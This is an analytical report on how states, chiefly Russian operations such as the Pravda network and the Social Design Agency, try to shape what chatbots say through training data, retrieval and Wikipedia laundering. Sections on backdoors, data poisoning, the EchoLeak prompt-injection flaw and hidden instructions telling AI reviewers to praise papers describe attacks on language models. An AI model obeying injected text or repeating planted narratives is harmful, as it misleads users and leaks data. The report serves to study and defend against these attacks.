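# State-sponsored manipulation of what language models say: narratives as an attack surface

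## How text on the web becomes a chatbot's answer

Governments have long paid for broadcasters, news agencies and covert websites to influence what people in other countries believe. Some governments and their contractors now also try to influence what AI chatbots tell those people, and they can do it without breaking into any computer. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learned to write by processing enormous amounts of text, most of it from the open web. Many chatbots also search the web before they reply. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore publish text that a chatbot may learn from or find in a search.

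Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and governs it, but most states still recognise the peninsula as Ukrainian. If a user asks a chatbot "Is Crimea part of Russia?", the answer depends on how the developer trained the model and on what the system finds if it runs a search.

### What training leaves in the model

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words: P(first word) × P(second word, given the first) × P(third word, given the first two), and so on. The training software takes a passage, compares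 the model's prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that word slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. FineWeb, an open collection of web text for pretraining, holds over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from mid-2013 to mid-2025, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026).

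Pretraining gives the model tendencies about which words follow which, not a library it can consult. The web's text on Crimea comes from Ukrainian newspapers, Russian news agencies, encyclopedias, diplomatic documents and forum arguments, and the model learns to continue all of them. It continues text that opens with "the Republic of Crimea" differently from text that opens with "the occupied peninsula". The continuation also depends on how often each kind of text appeared in the training data and on the wording and language of the question.

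A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters, or other models, prefer. At this stage, a model may learn to answer the Crimea question in an even tone and to separate who governs the peninsula from who has legal title to it. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which even small amounts of ideologically slanted training examples shifted a model's positions, and the shift carried over to other topics. Developers select most post-training material themselves, so an outsider has much less access to it than to the open web.

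### What happens when the chatbot searches

When a user types a question, the model receives it after a set of standing instructions from the developer about what kinds of answer to give and what to avoid. Some products then search the web every time. Others search only when the question seems to need it, typically because it concerns recent events. A question about the status of Crimea may or may not trigger a search, but one about this week's fighting there usually will.

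Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question. The system turns the question into search terms, collects matching pages, adds text from them to the prompt and asks the model to answer using that text. This process is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model still predicts the next word, as it did in pretraining, but it now predicts from the fetched passages as well. If most of them describe Crimea as a Russian region, the model becomes more likely to do the same, even though its weights have not changed. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) explains that when a topic has little reliable coverage, a "data void", the search returns whatever else exists.

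Many systems then attach citations, usually links to some of the pages. The linked page often supports the sentence, as readers tend to assume, but Sadeddine and colleagues list several ways citations can go wrong. A chatbot can cite a page that merely repeats the original source, attribute to a real source claims it does not contain, or invent a source. The first fault matters a good deal for state propaganda, because a claim from a government news agency may be credited to another website that copied it.

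### Two entrances for outside text

Text from the web enters a chatbot's answer through training data or retrieval, and propagandists face quite different conditions depending on which they target.

Text takes months at least to reach a chatbot's answers through training, because a crawler has to collect the page, the page has to pass the developer's filters, and the developer has to train and release a new model. Retrieval can work within days. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. By 2 November, Jessica Brandt had reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from the video, which she linked to Russia. A model whose training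 text ended in mid-2025 would have needed a search to find the video.

Once text has influenced a model's weights, deleting the web page does not remove that influence. It lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model, and the same text may still be in the archives used to train the next one. A retrieved page loses its influence as soon as it disappears from the search results. The company that runs the chatbot can also block a whole domain without changing the model, though this does not block copies of the text on other domains.

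The two routes also differ in how easily an outsider can trace an answer's sources. When a sentence comes from the weights alone, no link shows which documents contributed to it, and developers do not usually publish full details of their training text. Researchers therefore examine open collections such as FineWeb as a stand-in. Retrieval leaves links that anyone can collect and count, which makes it easier to audit chatbots by asking them a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers. Ordinary readers may still miss the source. For *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) put questions about elections to four AI assistants. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the text, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*.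 To identify the outlet in the other answers, a reader would have had to check the links and recognise where they led.

### Claims and narratives

A chatbot that states only true things can still spread propaganda, because much propaganda works through narratives. A claim is a single statement that someone can check. A narrative selects and connects claims, true or false, so that they suggest one reading of events.

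A chatbot can mislead its user by retrieving and faithfully summarising an account that contains only true statements. In a hypothetical country that has just held a close election, an account might report that three polling stations opened an hour late after a power cut, that the head of the election commission once worked for the governing party, that this party won by two points, and that a court dismissed the opposition's complaint without a hearing. All four statements are true, and together they suggest that the government stole the vote. But the account omits that the three stations also closed an hour late, that two of them are in districts where the governing party is strongest, and that the opposition filed its complaint after the legal deadline. A fact-checker who assessed the four statements separately would find no errors.

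Crimea is a real example of this. Li and colleagues observe that in coverage of the war, Russian media emphasise who controls territory in fact, while Ukrainian media emphasise who holds it under international law. Two articles, one of each kind, can be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers with opposite views of Crimea's status. Selection alone doesn't prove bad faith, because every historian and news editor selects. An account misleads when it leaves out facts that would change how readers understand it, and readers can notice the omission only if they already know those facts.

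In the standard vocabulary, propaganda need not contain a lie. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, uses the word for biased or misleading information that serves a political cause, and reserves "disinformation" for falsehoods spread deliberately to cause harm. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the assistants' answers about the Latvian election were generally factual. That did not rule out propaganda, and they went on to ask whose material the assistants were citing.

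### AI as tool and AI as target

Most discussion of AI and propaganda is about using AI to produce propaganda. Hanhijärvi, writing for a research centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats, traces how networks with links to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022 to make content more cheaply, in larger quantities and with more tailoring to individual readers. In *AI Manipulation*, the researcher Carl Miller (2026) instead describes propagandists who target the AI system itself, trying to change what it says by influencing the sources it draws on.

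Using a chatbot to make propaganda is distinct from manipulating what chatbots say, but the first can produce material for the second. In October 2026, OpenAI described an Iranian campaign that offered articles to news sites under the names of seven invented journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to tailor their drafts to particular editors, and about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 articles, according to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*. Reaching human readers was reason enough for the effort, but crawlers also gather articles from ordinary news sites and searches return them, so a chatbot may later treat them as independent reporting.

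### How machines became an audience

Since the 1990s website owners have practised search engine optimisation (SEO), which means arranging pages so that crawlers find them and search engines rank them highly. Propagandists did this too. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a similar trade grew up around chatbots. Its practitioners call it generative engine optimisation, and companies use it to sell things. Miller defines its purpose as making AI systems as likely as possible to retrieve, cite or summarise a given text.

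John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who runs fake news sites, told an audience in the city that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who reported the remark for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, described the event as a conference of Russian officials. The blog gnidaproject, in *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*, describes a more modest event, a round table held on 27 January 2025 at the Moscow House of Nationalities under the auspices of two civic organisations. The difference affects how far Dougan's words can be treated as state policy. They are good evidence that at least one propagandist had the idea of influencing AI this way, but they don't show that it works.

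On 26 February 2025, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* introduced the term "LLM grooming". Sophia Freuden, the report's primary author according to EU DisinfoLab, and her colleagues had been studying the Pravda network, a group of automated websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites were awkward to use and drew very few visitors, yet they published at enormous volume, so the researchers concluded that the most likely audience was automated. They distinguished grooming from ordinary SEO by its malign intent to make models more likely to reproduce "a certain narrative or worldview". They considered it close to data poisoning, which corrupts the data behind an AI system to disrupt its output, but much more covert.

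This was an inference from the design of the websites, and the researchers were fairly open about its limits. They gave two other possible motives. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people, news sites and Wikipedia editors come across the material. Or they might be relying on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim after seeing it repeatedly, which could be stronger when the claim seems to come from several sources. The operators could have more than one of these motives. The researchers also conceded that nobody outside the AI companies knew whether developers remove duplicate text before training, which matters a great deal because the network consists of copies. Their argument from timing is weaker than it looks. They treated the network's start in February 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, as evidence of the motive, but a footnote in the same report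 says the network was founded in early 2022.

The term "LLM grooming" spread quickly. Within ten days, Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) had quoted it to a general readership. By April 2026, the inference about intent had become more confident, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the network as "almost certainly" intended to shape the responses of certain models. The term's meaning also widened. Freuden and her colleagues used it mainly for training data, whereas ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, applies it to attempts to exploit data voids in search. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues use it in the title of a study that attributes most of what it found to the way AI assistants retrieve sources rather than to coordinated interference. Because usage varies so much, it is safest to define LLM grooming narrowly, as publishing material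 in bulk with the aim of making language models repeat it. This definition covers both training data and retrieval, whether or not any model has repeated the material.

A reader can check which state owns an outlet, who directs its editors and what the evidence is, but whether the outlet is called "hostile" depends mostly on who is speaking. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues count citations of "hostile-state" sources, a category that makes sense for a centre with NATO accreditation. An official in Moscow would apply the same word to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the US government funds. Counting state media by country does not show who is manipulating whom, either. In the English part of Li and colleagues' collection, the United States has the most state-media pages of any country, 15.7 million against Russia's 8.26 million. Some 58% of the American pages come from outlets that the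 researchers class as state-controlled, but only because State Media Monitor, the database behind their labels, moved the US Agency for Global Media out of its independent category in 2025. Under the previous year's label, all the American pages would have counted as independent. The new label also covers pages that the agency's stations published long before the change.

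## How manipulation by narrative differs from a flaw in code

Calling an outlet hostile is a political judgement, of a kind that security engineers seldom have to make when they look for software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its developers did not intend. Suppose a library's website pastes whatever visitors type in its search box into a database command. A visitor who types a piece of database code instead of a book title might get back the names and addresses of every borrower. The same input causes the same leak every time, so anyone with a copy of the software can confirm the flaw. The developer can then rewrite a few lines so that the database treats visitors' text only as text, and repeat the attack to check that it fails.

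The security industry built its routines around flaws in code. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly reported flaw a number, and each record names the product, usually rates the severity and links to any fix. This works because ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. Programmers make mistakes, but the software's behaviour is largely predictable, as Rescorla explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). A language model's behaviour comes from training instead, and its developers cannot reliably predict how it will respond to a new input, even one that closely resembles its training examples.

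### What changes when the input is a narrative

Someone who exploits a flaw in a library's search box gets past a restriction to reach records closed to the public, but a propagandist can influence a chatbot without getting past anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers partly by what they control: the training data, the questions put to a system, the documents it reads while running, or the model itself. A propagandist needs to control only some of the text that the developer has chosen to collect.

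It is also unclear whether the chatbot has malfunctioned. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "integrity violation" for cases where an attacker forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants. A chatbot that accurately summarises a slanted account of a disputed election has met its objective if that objective is to summarise what news sites are reporting, but not if it is to give users a fair picture of the election. Most developers would probably want the chatbot to do both.

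Many models give different answers when a user repeats a prompt, so a test can only estimate how often a false answer appears, and small samples can mislead. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false story in 20% of its answers. An auditor who asks 20 times should expect about four bad answers. After the developer announces a fix, the auditor asks another 20 times and gets two. The fix may have halved the rate, but even if it did nothing, the auditor would get two or fewer bad answers about one time in five (a binomial probability of 0.21). Even a high, steady rate doesn't show that planted text caused the false answers. To show that, the auditor would need to know how the chatbot would have answered if nobody had published the text, which outsiders usually can't observe.

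The library's developer could fix the flaw by changing one place in the code, but a chatbot's developer has no such place to change. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that in May 2025, after some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda domains, NewsGuard's analysts found that those chatbots still repeated Russian falsehoods and now cited other pro-Russian sources for them. The Pravda network also keeps adding new domains, and blocking them all would leave the original sources online. NewsGuard sells data for filtering out such claims, so it benefits if AI companies conclude that they can't manage alone, but the difficulty is real.

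A library's leak of a borrower's address can be confirmed without checking whether the address is correct, but planted text has to be judged on its content, and some content is much easier to judge than the rest. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media circulated a story that the strike had killed a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen who was training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military told NewsGuard that it had no F-16 instructor of that name, yet several chatbots repeated the story. The Danish military is an interested party, but it would know who its instructors are. No comparable authority could rule on a narrative about why the war began.

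Developers face the same problem when they select training text. Rescorla doubts they can ever filter out disinformation perfectly, because they have no independent record of which text is accurate. He also mentions Chinese models that refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Some designers may regard the refusal as correct behaviour, while historians regard it as censorship, and testing the software will not settle who is right.

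The law also treats the two activities differently. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, while publishing a slanted account of a war is usually legal in democracies, as is much false political speech. Exceptions include defamation law and the European Union sanctions that have banned several Russian state broadcasters since 2022. The United States requires agents of foreign governments to register and to label what they distribute. These rules apply to particular publishers or statements, whether or not the material reaches a language model.

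### Backdoors and prompt injection

Some ways of manipulating a language model resemble a software flaw much more closely. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. It can enter through ordinary web pages, as propaganda does. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who buy web domains that appear on a published list of training pages and replace their content. Rescorla cites an experiment that needed only 250 poisoned examples.

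A tester who knows a backdoor's trigger can show objectively that the backdoor works. For example, a model might write safe computer code normally and insecure code whenever the trigger is present, and the tester can demonstrate this difference repeatedly. Backdoors are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never find the backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and safety training.

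Prompt injection has much the same cause as the flaw in the library's search box. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, so it can wrongly follow a sentence in an email or web page as an instruction. In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed such a flaw, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's emails and documents. An outsider could make Copilot send out confidential data without any user clicking anything.

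The security industry could handle EchoLeak in the usual way. The flaw has a number, CVE-2025-32711, and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, displays a record that places it in the general class of injection flaws, along with the library's flaw. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, partly because Microsoft counted effects beyond Copilot. Experts therefore disagreed about how bad the flaw was but agreed that it was one, because a leak of confidential data is a failure whatever the data contain. US officials recorded no known exploitation, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, as SecurityWeek reported. The fix did not solve prompt injection in general, and Vassilev and colleagues conclude that no current defence fully protects against it.

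Injection comes closest to propaganda when the attacker wants a favourable opinion rather than data. According to Rescorla, a researcher in 2025 found 18 scientific papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. An editor can remove this manipulation by deleting the hidden sentence. A propaganda article works like a paper that wins over an AI reviewer by overstating its results and leaving out a failed experiment. Such a paper contains no instruction to delete, and the reviewer processes it exactly as the developer intended.

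### How security taxonomies class the problem

The main catalogues of threats to AI systems all cover threats similar to propaganda, but they classify it differently. In the NIST taxonomy, the Jepp Hansen story could count as an integrity violation, either through data poisoning or through the documents a chatbot reads while running. Vassilev and colleagues call the scale and variety of web training data "a large potential attack surface", but their index of attacks on generative AI has no entry for propaganda as such. They exclude failures without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

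This makes the classification depend on intent. A chatbot repeating the Hansen story is in scope if someone planted the story for machines to find, but not if a newspaper published it in error, even if the answer is identical in both cases. An analyst would have to know why the publisher published the text, and that is disputed for much of the material in this field.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, ranks the main risks of applications built on language models. Its latest list, from August 2026, has a category for misinformation, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a decision. Propaganda would fit this category, even if every statement in it were true. So would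 misleading output that involves no attacker, since the possible causes include hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data. One recommended remedy is to base answers on authoritative sources, which is good advice for a question about medicine doses but much harder to apply to one about the status of Crimea.

Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in OWASP's 2026 list, while the poisoning of data and models fell from fourth to fifth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the ranking's weight and 7,714 recorded incidents make up the rest. Practitioners placed misinformation near the bottom, but by incidents alone it would have ranked near the top, the widest gap on the list. These rankings are weak evidence about state propaganda, because the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, where a slanted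 answer about a war has no obvious reason to appear. Invicti, a security company, illustrates the category with a coding assistant that reports a non-existent bug and wastes three hours of an engineer's time.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *Poison Training Data* covers altering data to give a model a hidden weakness that a later trigger activates, a description that fits a backdoor much better than a news article. *RAG Poisoning* covers contaminating the material that a system retrieves, whether with injected instructions or with false or misleading information. The closest match to propaganda is *Retrieval Content Crafting*, which covers writing content that users' queries will retrieve and that will influence those users. The content doesn't need to include an injected instruction, so the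 attack can consist entirely of ordinary prose. However, the entry requires the attacker to get the content into the "victim's database". That fits a company's internal document store better than the open web, where propaganda stays on the publisher's own site until a search engine finds it.

### Security practices that carry over

Software companies keep records of where the components of a product came from, and AI developers can do the same with text. DFRLab checked Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in this way and found Pravda material in it. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. The publisher of a dataset posts the hashes so that anyone who downloads the data can confirm that nobody has altered it. This catches an attacker who has taken over a domain and replaced its pages, but not a page that was already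 propaganda when the publisher collected it. Records of origin can show who published a text, but the developer still has to decide whether to use it.

Regular testing also carries over from software. Software teams rerun old tests after each update to check whether old flaws have returned, and auditors can do the same with questions. For example, NewsGuard's monthly audits, in which analysts pose as a voter or a concerned parent, showed that chatbots kept repeating false claims after they stopped citing Pravda sites. But outside auditors see only the answers to their own questions. Sadeghi points out that when a chatbot repeats a falsehood in a private conversation, there is no post to flag and no count of how many people saw it. The companies that hold the chat logs could monitor far more.

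Researchers can also share reports of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI systems, includes the Pravda network, which gives researchers a common reference for the case, much as a CVE number does for a software flaw. Unlike the EchoLeak record, the entry can't end with an official fix, but it can help other companies look for the same domains and copied passages in their own data. Researchers usually report software flaws to the vendor privately so that attackers don't learn of them before the repair. Secrecy matters less here because propagandists already know what they have published.

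The advice security specialists now give about prompt injection is much less useful against manipulation by narrative. OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone does fool it. A developer can follow this advice with an assistant like Copilot by limiting what data it can send and to whom. But when a user asks a chatbot about a war, the system produces only an answer, and limiting the chatbot's other powers does not stop that answer from being slanted. Rescorla makes the same point about the rigged reviews, noting that restricting a model's actions can stop it from leaking files but not from praising a bad paper.

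### When "attack surface" misleads

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. Training data and web search are such points, so the term fits chatbots, but it misleads when people treat everything that comes in as malware. An analyst can work out what malware does without considering what its author believes, and a company loses nothing by deleting it. But if a developer removed every trace of Moscow's account of Crimea, the chatbot could not give a good answer to a student who asks how Russia justifies the annexation.

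Words such as "infected", which Sadeghi uses to describe chatbots that repeated the Hansen story, also imply that the system was once healthy. That implication is reasonable for the Hansen story, because nobody had told it before January 2025. But models learned from conflicting accounts of Crimea from the start, so a developer has no earlier, uninfected view of it to restore.

Any government can adopt the vocabulary of security. Vladimir Putin complained at an AI conference in November 2023 that Western search engines and generative models were often selective and biased and sometimes ignored Russian culture. A Chinese official could describe accounts of the Tiananmen massacre in training data as an attack on Chinese models, and the security terminology would not show what was wrong with that. A company that removes a text on security grounds has made an editorial decision, but it may avoid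 the public argument that such decisions usually attract.

Companies that sell "narrative intelligence", software that tracks how stories spread online, also have a commercial reason to stretch the terminology, and they promote the phrase "narrative attack". Patterson is head of corporate communications at one such company, Blackbird.AI. In *State-Sponsored Narrative Warfare Is an Enterprise Threat* (2026), he writes that the attack surface now "extends into perception" and urges companies to handle narrative threats in their security operations centres, the teams that watch for intrusions. Blackbird.AI associates narrative attacks with misinformation and disinformation, but Patterson describes them mainly by the damage they do. In his account, an attack can begin around a war, sanctions or a public health crisis and then turn against a company, its leaders or its share price. He doesn't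 explain how to tell such an attack from accurate reporting that does the same damage, so a company that kept trading in Russia after 2022 could call truthful coverage of this a narrative attack.

The language of security is easier to justify when it describes how publishers behave than when it describes what they say. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, has used websites called the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", made to look like American local newspapers. Anyone can establish that these sites are fake without holding a view on Ukraine, and can identify invented reporters, concealed owners and mass automated copying in the same way. A developer who excludes a site for lying about who runs it can apply the same rule to an American or a Ukrainian operation. The rule would not affect a state broadcaster that publishes openly under its own name, though a chatbot may draw on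 its articles just as readily.

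## How state operators produce material for AI systems to read

The Pravda network is the group most often accused of LLM grooming. Its operators mostly copy other people's stories onto sites that look like news portals for particular countries, whereas the people behind Storm-1516 invent their own stories.

### What the Pravda network publishes

Almost every account of the network repeats the American Sunlight Project's figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that they appeared on 150 domains and covered 49 countries. The figure is probably an estimate, reliable only as an order of magnitude. Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* reports that the project also observed at least 20,000 articles in 48 hours, and 10,000 a day comes to 3.65 million a year. DFRLab's *Russia's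 Pravda network in numbers*, which introduced a public dashboard of the network's output, gives a total of 3.7 million across all years. If both numbers were exact counts, the sites would have published almost nothing outside 2024.

DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* summarises forensic work linking the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, and to its owner. The Czech news site Centrum.cz names him as Yevgeny Shevchenko and publishes a biography compiled by the EK Stratcom Centre, a group of exiled Russian professionals who advise Western governments on Kremlin operations. Shevchenko was born in Simferopol in 1988 and worked in web development and search engine optimisation. In 2015 and 2016 he worked for Krymtekhnologii, a state firm that ran official websites for the Russian administration of Crimea, and in 2019 he registered TigerWeb. He began building the network after the full-scale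 invasion of Ukraine, adding 41 domains between April and December 2022. The European Union sanctioned him in July 2025.

This is good evidence of who runs the sites but somewhat weaker evidence of who pays for them. The biography records only one payment from Krymtekhnologii after he left, 75,200 roubles in 2018 (roughly 1,200 dollars at the time), which would not have paid for a network in dozens of languages.

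The most detailed analysis of one edition is by Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, who examined hundreds of thousands of articles on the German site. Centrum.cz reports that the site had published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023. About 80% of the sources were channels on the messaging service Telegram, including those of Russian state media such as RT and obscure accounts with names like "Lame Duck". The articles tended to portray Russia favourably and Germany as a country in economic and social decline. Bews also found invented stories, deepfake photographs and translation errors.

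DFRLab's counts of the news outlets cited across the network include 59,000 citations of the tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda and 54,000 of RT. Each is under 2% of the total, so most of the material must come from elsewhere. The German edition may be slowing down. It published 800,000 articles over three years, an average of about 730 a day, but NDR counted about 100 a day in June 2026.

### The case for a machine audience

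Bews concluded that the German articles are meant mainly for chatbots. The American Sunlight Project inferred something similar about the network from its awkward pages and few visitors. The translation errors Bews found also support this conclusion, since a publisher who wanted human readers would probably fix them.

The English site's files for crawlers give this argument some support. DFRLab examined its robots.txt, which specifies the pages crawlers may visit, and its sitemap, which lists the site's pages. Together they let a crawler find and copy the entire site quickly. But publishers who want to appear in Google normally have a sitemap, and Shevchenko spent his career in search optimisation. The files show that he wanted crawlers to read his pages, but not whether he wanted those of AI companies or only those of search engines.

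Other motives could also explain these sites. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how the network keeps material from EU-sanctioned Russian outlets available to readers in the EU. An operator who reports output to a sponsor might also prefer volume to quality, because articles are easy to count. So there is stronger evidence that machines are among the intended readers than that chatbots are the main target.

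NDR also asked chatbots 30 questions, and two of the answers cited the Pravda network. If the questions were a random sample of what Germans ask about such topics, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 22%, so the test shows little more than that such citations are not routine. NDR counted only open citations, so it would have missed a chatbot that took a Pravda story from Wikipedia. NewsGuard's better-known audit counted how often chatbots repeated false claims, with or without a link.

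The closest we have to direct testimony about intent comes from Dougan, the American in Moscow who said that Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The EK Stratcom Centre thinks he probably had some part in the network's influence on AI systems, but that is the judgement of one advocacy group. Bernhard (2026), in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront*, reports that a hack of Dougan's systems has exposed his financiers and the extent of his work for the Russian side. This makes his remark harder to dismiss as the boast of a lone enthusiast, though it doesn't show what Shevchenko intended.

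### Project 2026

For another Russian operation, researchers have internal files that are closer to written orders. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm sanctioned by the United States, Britain and the European Union, first became known in the West for Doppelgänger, a campaign of counterfeit news sites. In 2026 reporters at Delfi Estonia obtained internal SDA documents and chat screenshots and shared them with other media. For the Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 of the files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026.

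The plan that Bloomberg calls Project 2026 lists eight projects. *Projects 2026*, an English translation on the blog of the exiled Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky, gives the monthly targets. Two of the eight are "self-populating knowledge bases", in effect copies of Wikipedia, one for Germany and one for Armenia. The German database already held over 200,000 pages, and the Armenian one over 50,000. For each, staff were to edit 100 articles a month, add 100 images and promote the edited pages in search engines through "behavioural factors", which in Russian search marketing usually means faking visits and clicks to make a page look popular.

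At 100 edits a month, the agency would alter 1,200 pages of the German clone in a year, or 0.6% of it. The rest would remain an ordinary encyclopedia, which would disguise the altered pages. A reader or developer who sampled a few dozen pages would probably find nothing wrong.

The last target for each clone concerns AI directly, but its meaning is unclear. In translation it reads "'Training' 6 AI platforms on the edited articles — 500 per month". Baker and Bengani take it to mean training six platforms a month. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen* describes the agency feeding some 500 hand-edited articles into the platforms each month, while Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) says that 500 new pages are to be added to the clone each month. Since the plan allows for only 100 edited articles a month, the 500 may refer to separate attempts to get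 a platform to take in an article. An outside agency also cannot train ChatGPT in the technical sense. It can publish pages and hope that a crawler collects them, or paste text into conversations and hope that the developer later trains on those conversations. The plan shows that the agency wanted AI systems to absorb its edits, but not that it had a method for achieving this.

A separate and more concrete proposal, dated 14 April 2026, concerned Armenia, where parliamentary elections were due on 7 June. Editors would track which pages of the clone drew the most readers and insert their own narratives there. The plan included a page attributing invented crimes to a leading politician. The agency wanted a Turkish host to hide Russia's involvement. It expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months, so it evidently had human readers in mind as well as AI systems.

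The leaked plan also includes a sham think tank with sites in four languages. Each site would publish 50 reworked reports a month from respected institutes "on topics favorable to us". A screenshot in the files shows one such site, the World Center for Strategic Studies. One of its lead articles summarises a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concludes that Europe faces a political and economic crisis. Baker and Bengani report that the original paper contains no such conclusion.

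### What the leaked files can prove

Most of the files carry no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers judged them genuine because their content and style resembled SDA documents that the US Justice Department and European media had published in 2024. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University who worked on the earlier leak, told the German outlet t-online he had little doubt the files were genuine.

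Bloomberg's own check is stronger because it didn't depend on anyone's judgment of style. Screenshots in the leak showed 42 websites inside the operation's content management system. Baker and Bengani looked these up in historical records of the Domain Name System, which links web addresses to the machines that host them. All 42 had existed, and almost all had used a single Russian internet address that also appears in the files. A forger would have found that very hard to arrange after the fact.

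They also found three sites, registered in January, that hosted Russian-language copies of Wikipedia pages about Armenia. On one of them, the page about the Armenian diaspora no longer mentioned the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The company hosting that site had an office in Turkey, as the proposal required, and websites belonging to an SDA partner credited their images to the company. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits together well. The internet provider suspended all three sites on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the politician whom Russian operators had attacked most, won the election decisively.

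The Kremlin's part is also fairly well documented. In the leaked chats, one user discusses funding and waits for approval from someone with the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff of the presidential administration. A spreadsheet identifies the user as Sofia Zakharova, an official in the same administration. But Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) caution in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* that many files have no clear author, so it isn't always possible to tell whether the agency, the administration or someone else initiated a given plan.

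The dates also don't quite agree. The agency created the plan on 15 January 2026, according to the file's metadata, and the plan describes the think tank's English site as already launched. But Laine and colleagues found that the World Center's domain dates only from 30 March. The agency may have edited the file later, moved the site from another address, or told its client that the site was finished when it wasn't.

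Some readers have mistaken a plan for a result. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. An AI system wrote its summary and classification, which the OECD doesn't endorse as its own view. That text describes the 200,000 planned or prepared web pages as "thousands of fake websites" and the campaign as already influencing what AI systems produce. Bloomberg didn't report that. People who ask a chatbot about Project 2026 may well get the OECD version.

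### Laundering through Wikipedia

An operator who can't replace Wikipedia can still try to get claims into it. Laundering means passing a claim through intermediaries until its origin is no longer visible, and a Wikipedia reference is a very good intermediary. Suppose a Telegram channel posts a false story about a Ukrainian general. The Pravda network republishes it as a news article with a web address, and a Wikipedia editor cites that article in the general's biography. A chatbot that draws on the biography will credit Wikipedia, which is two steps removed from the Telegram channel.

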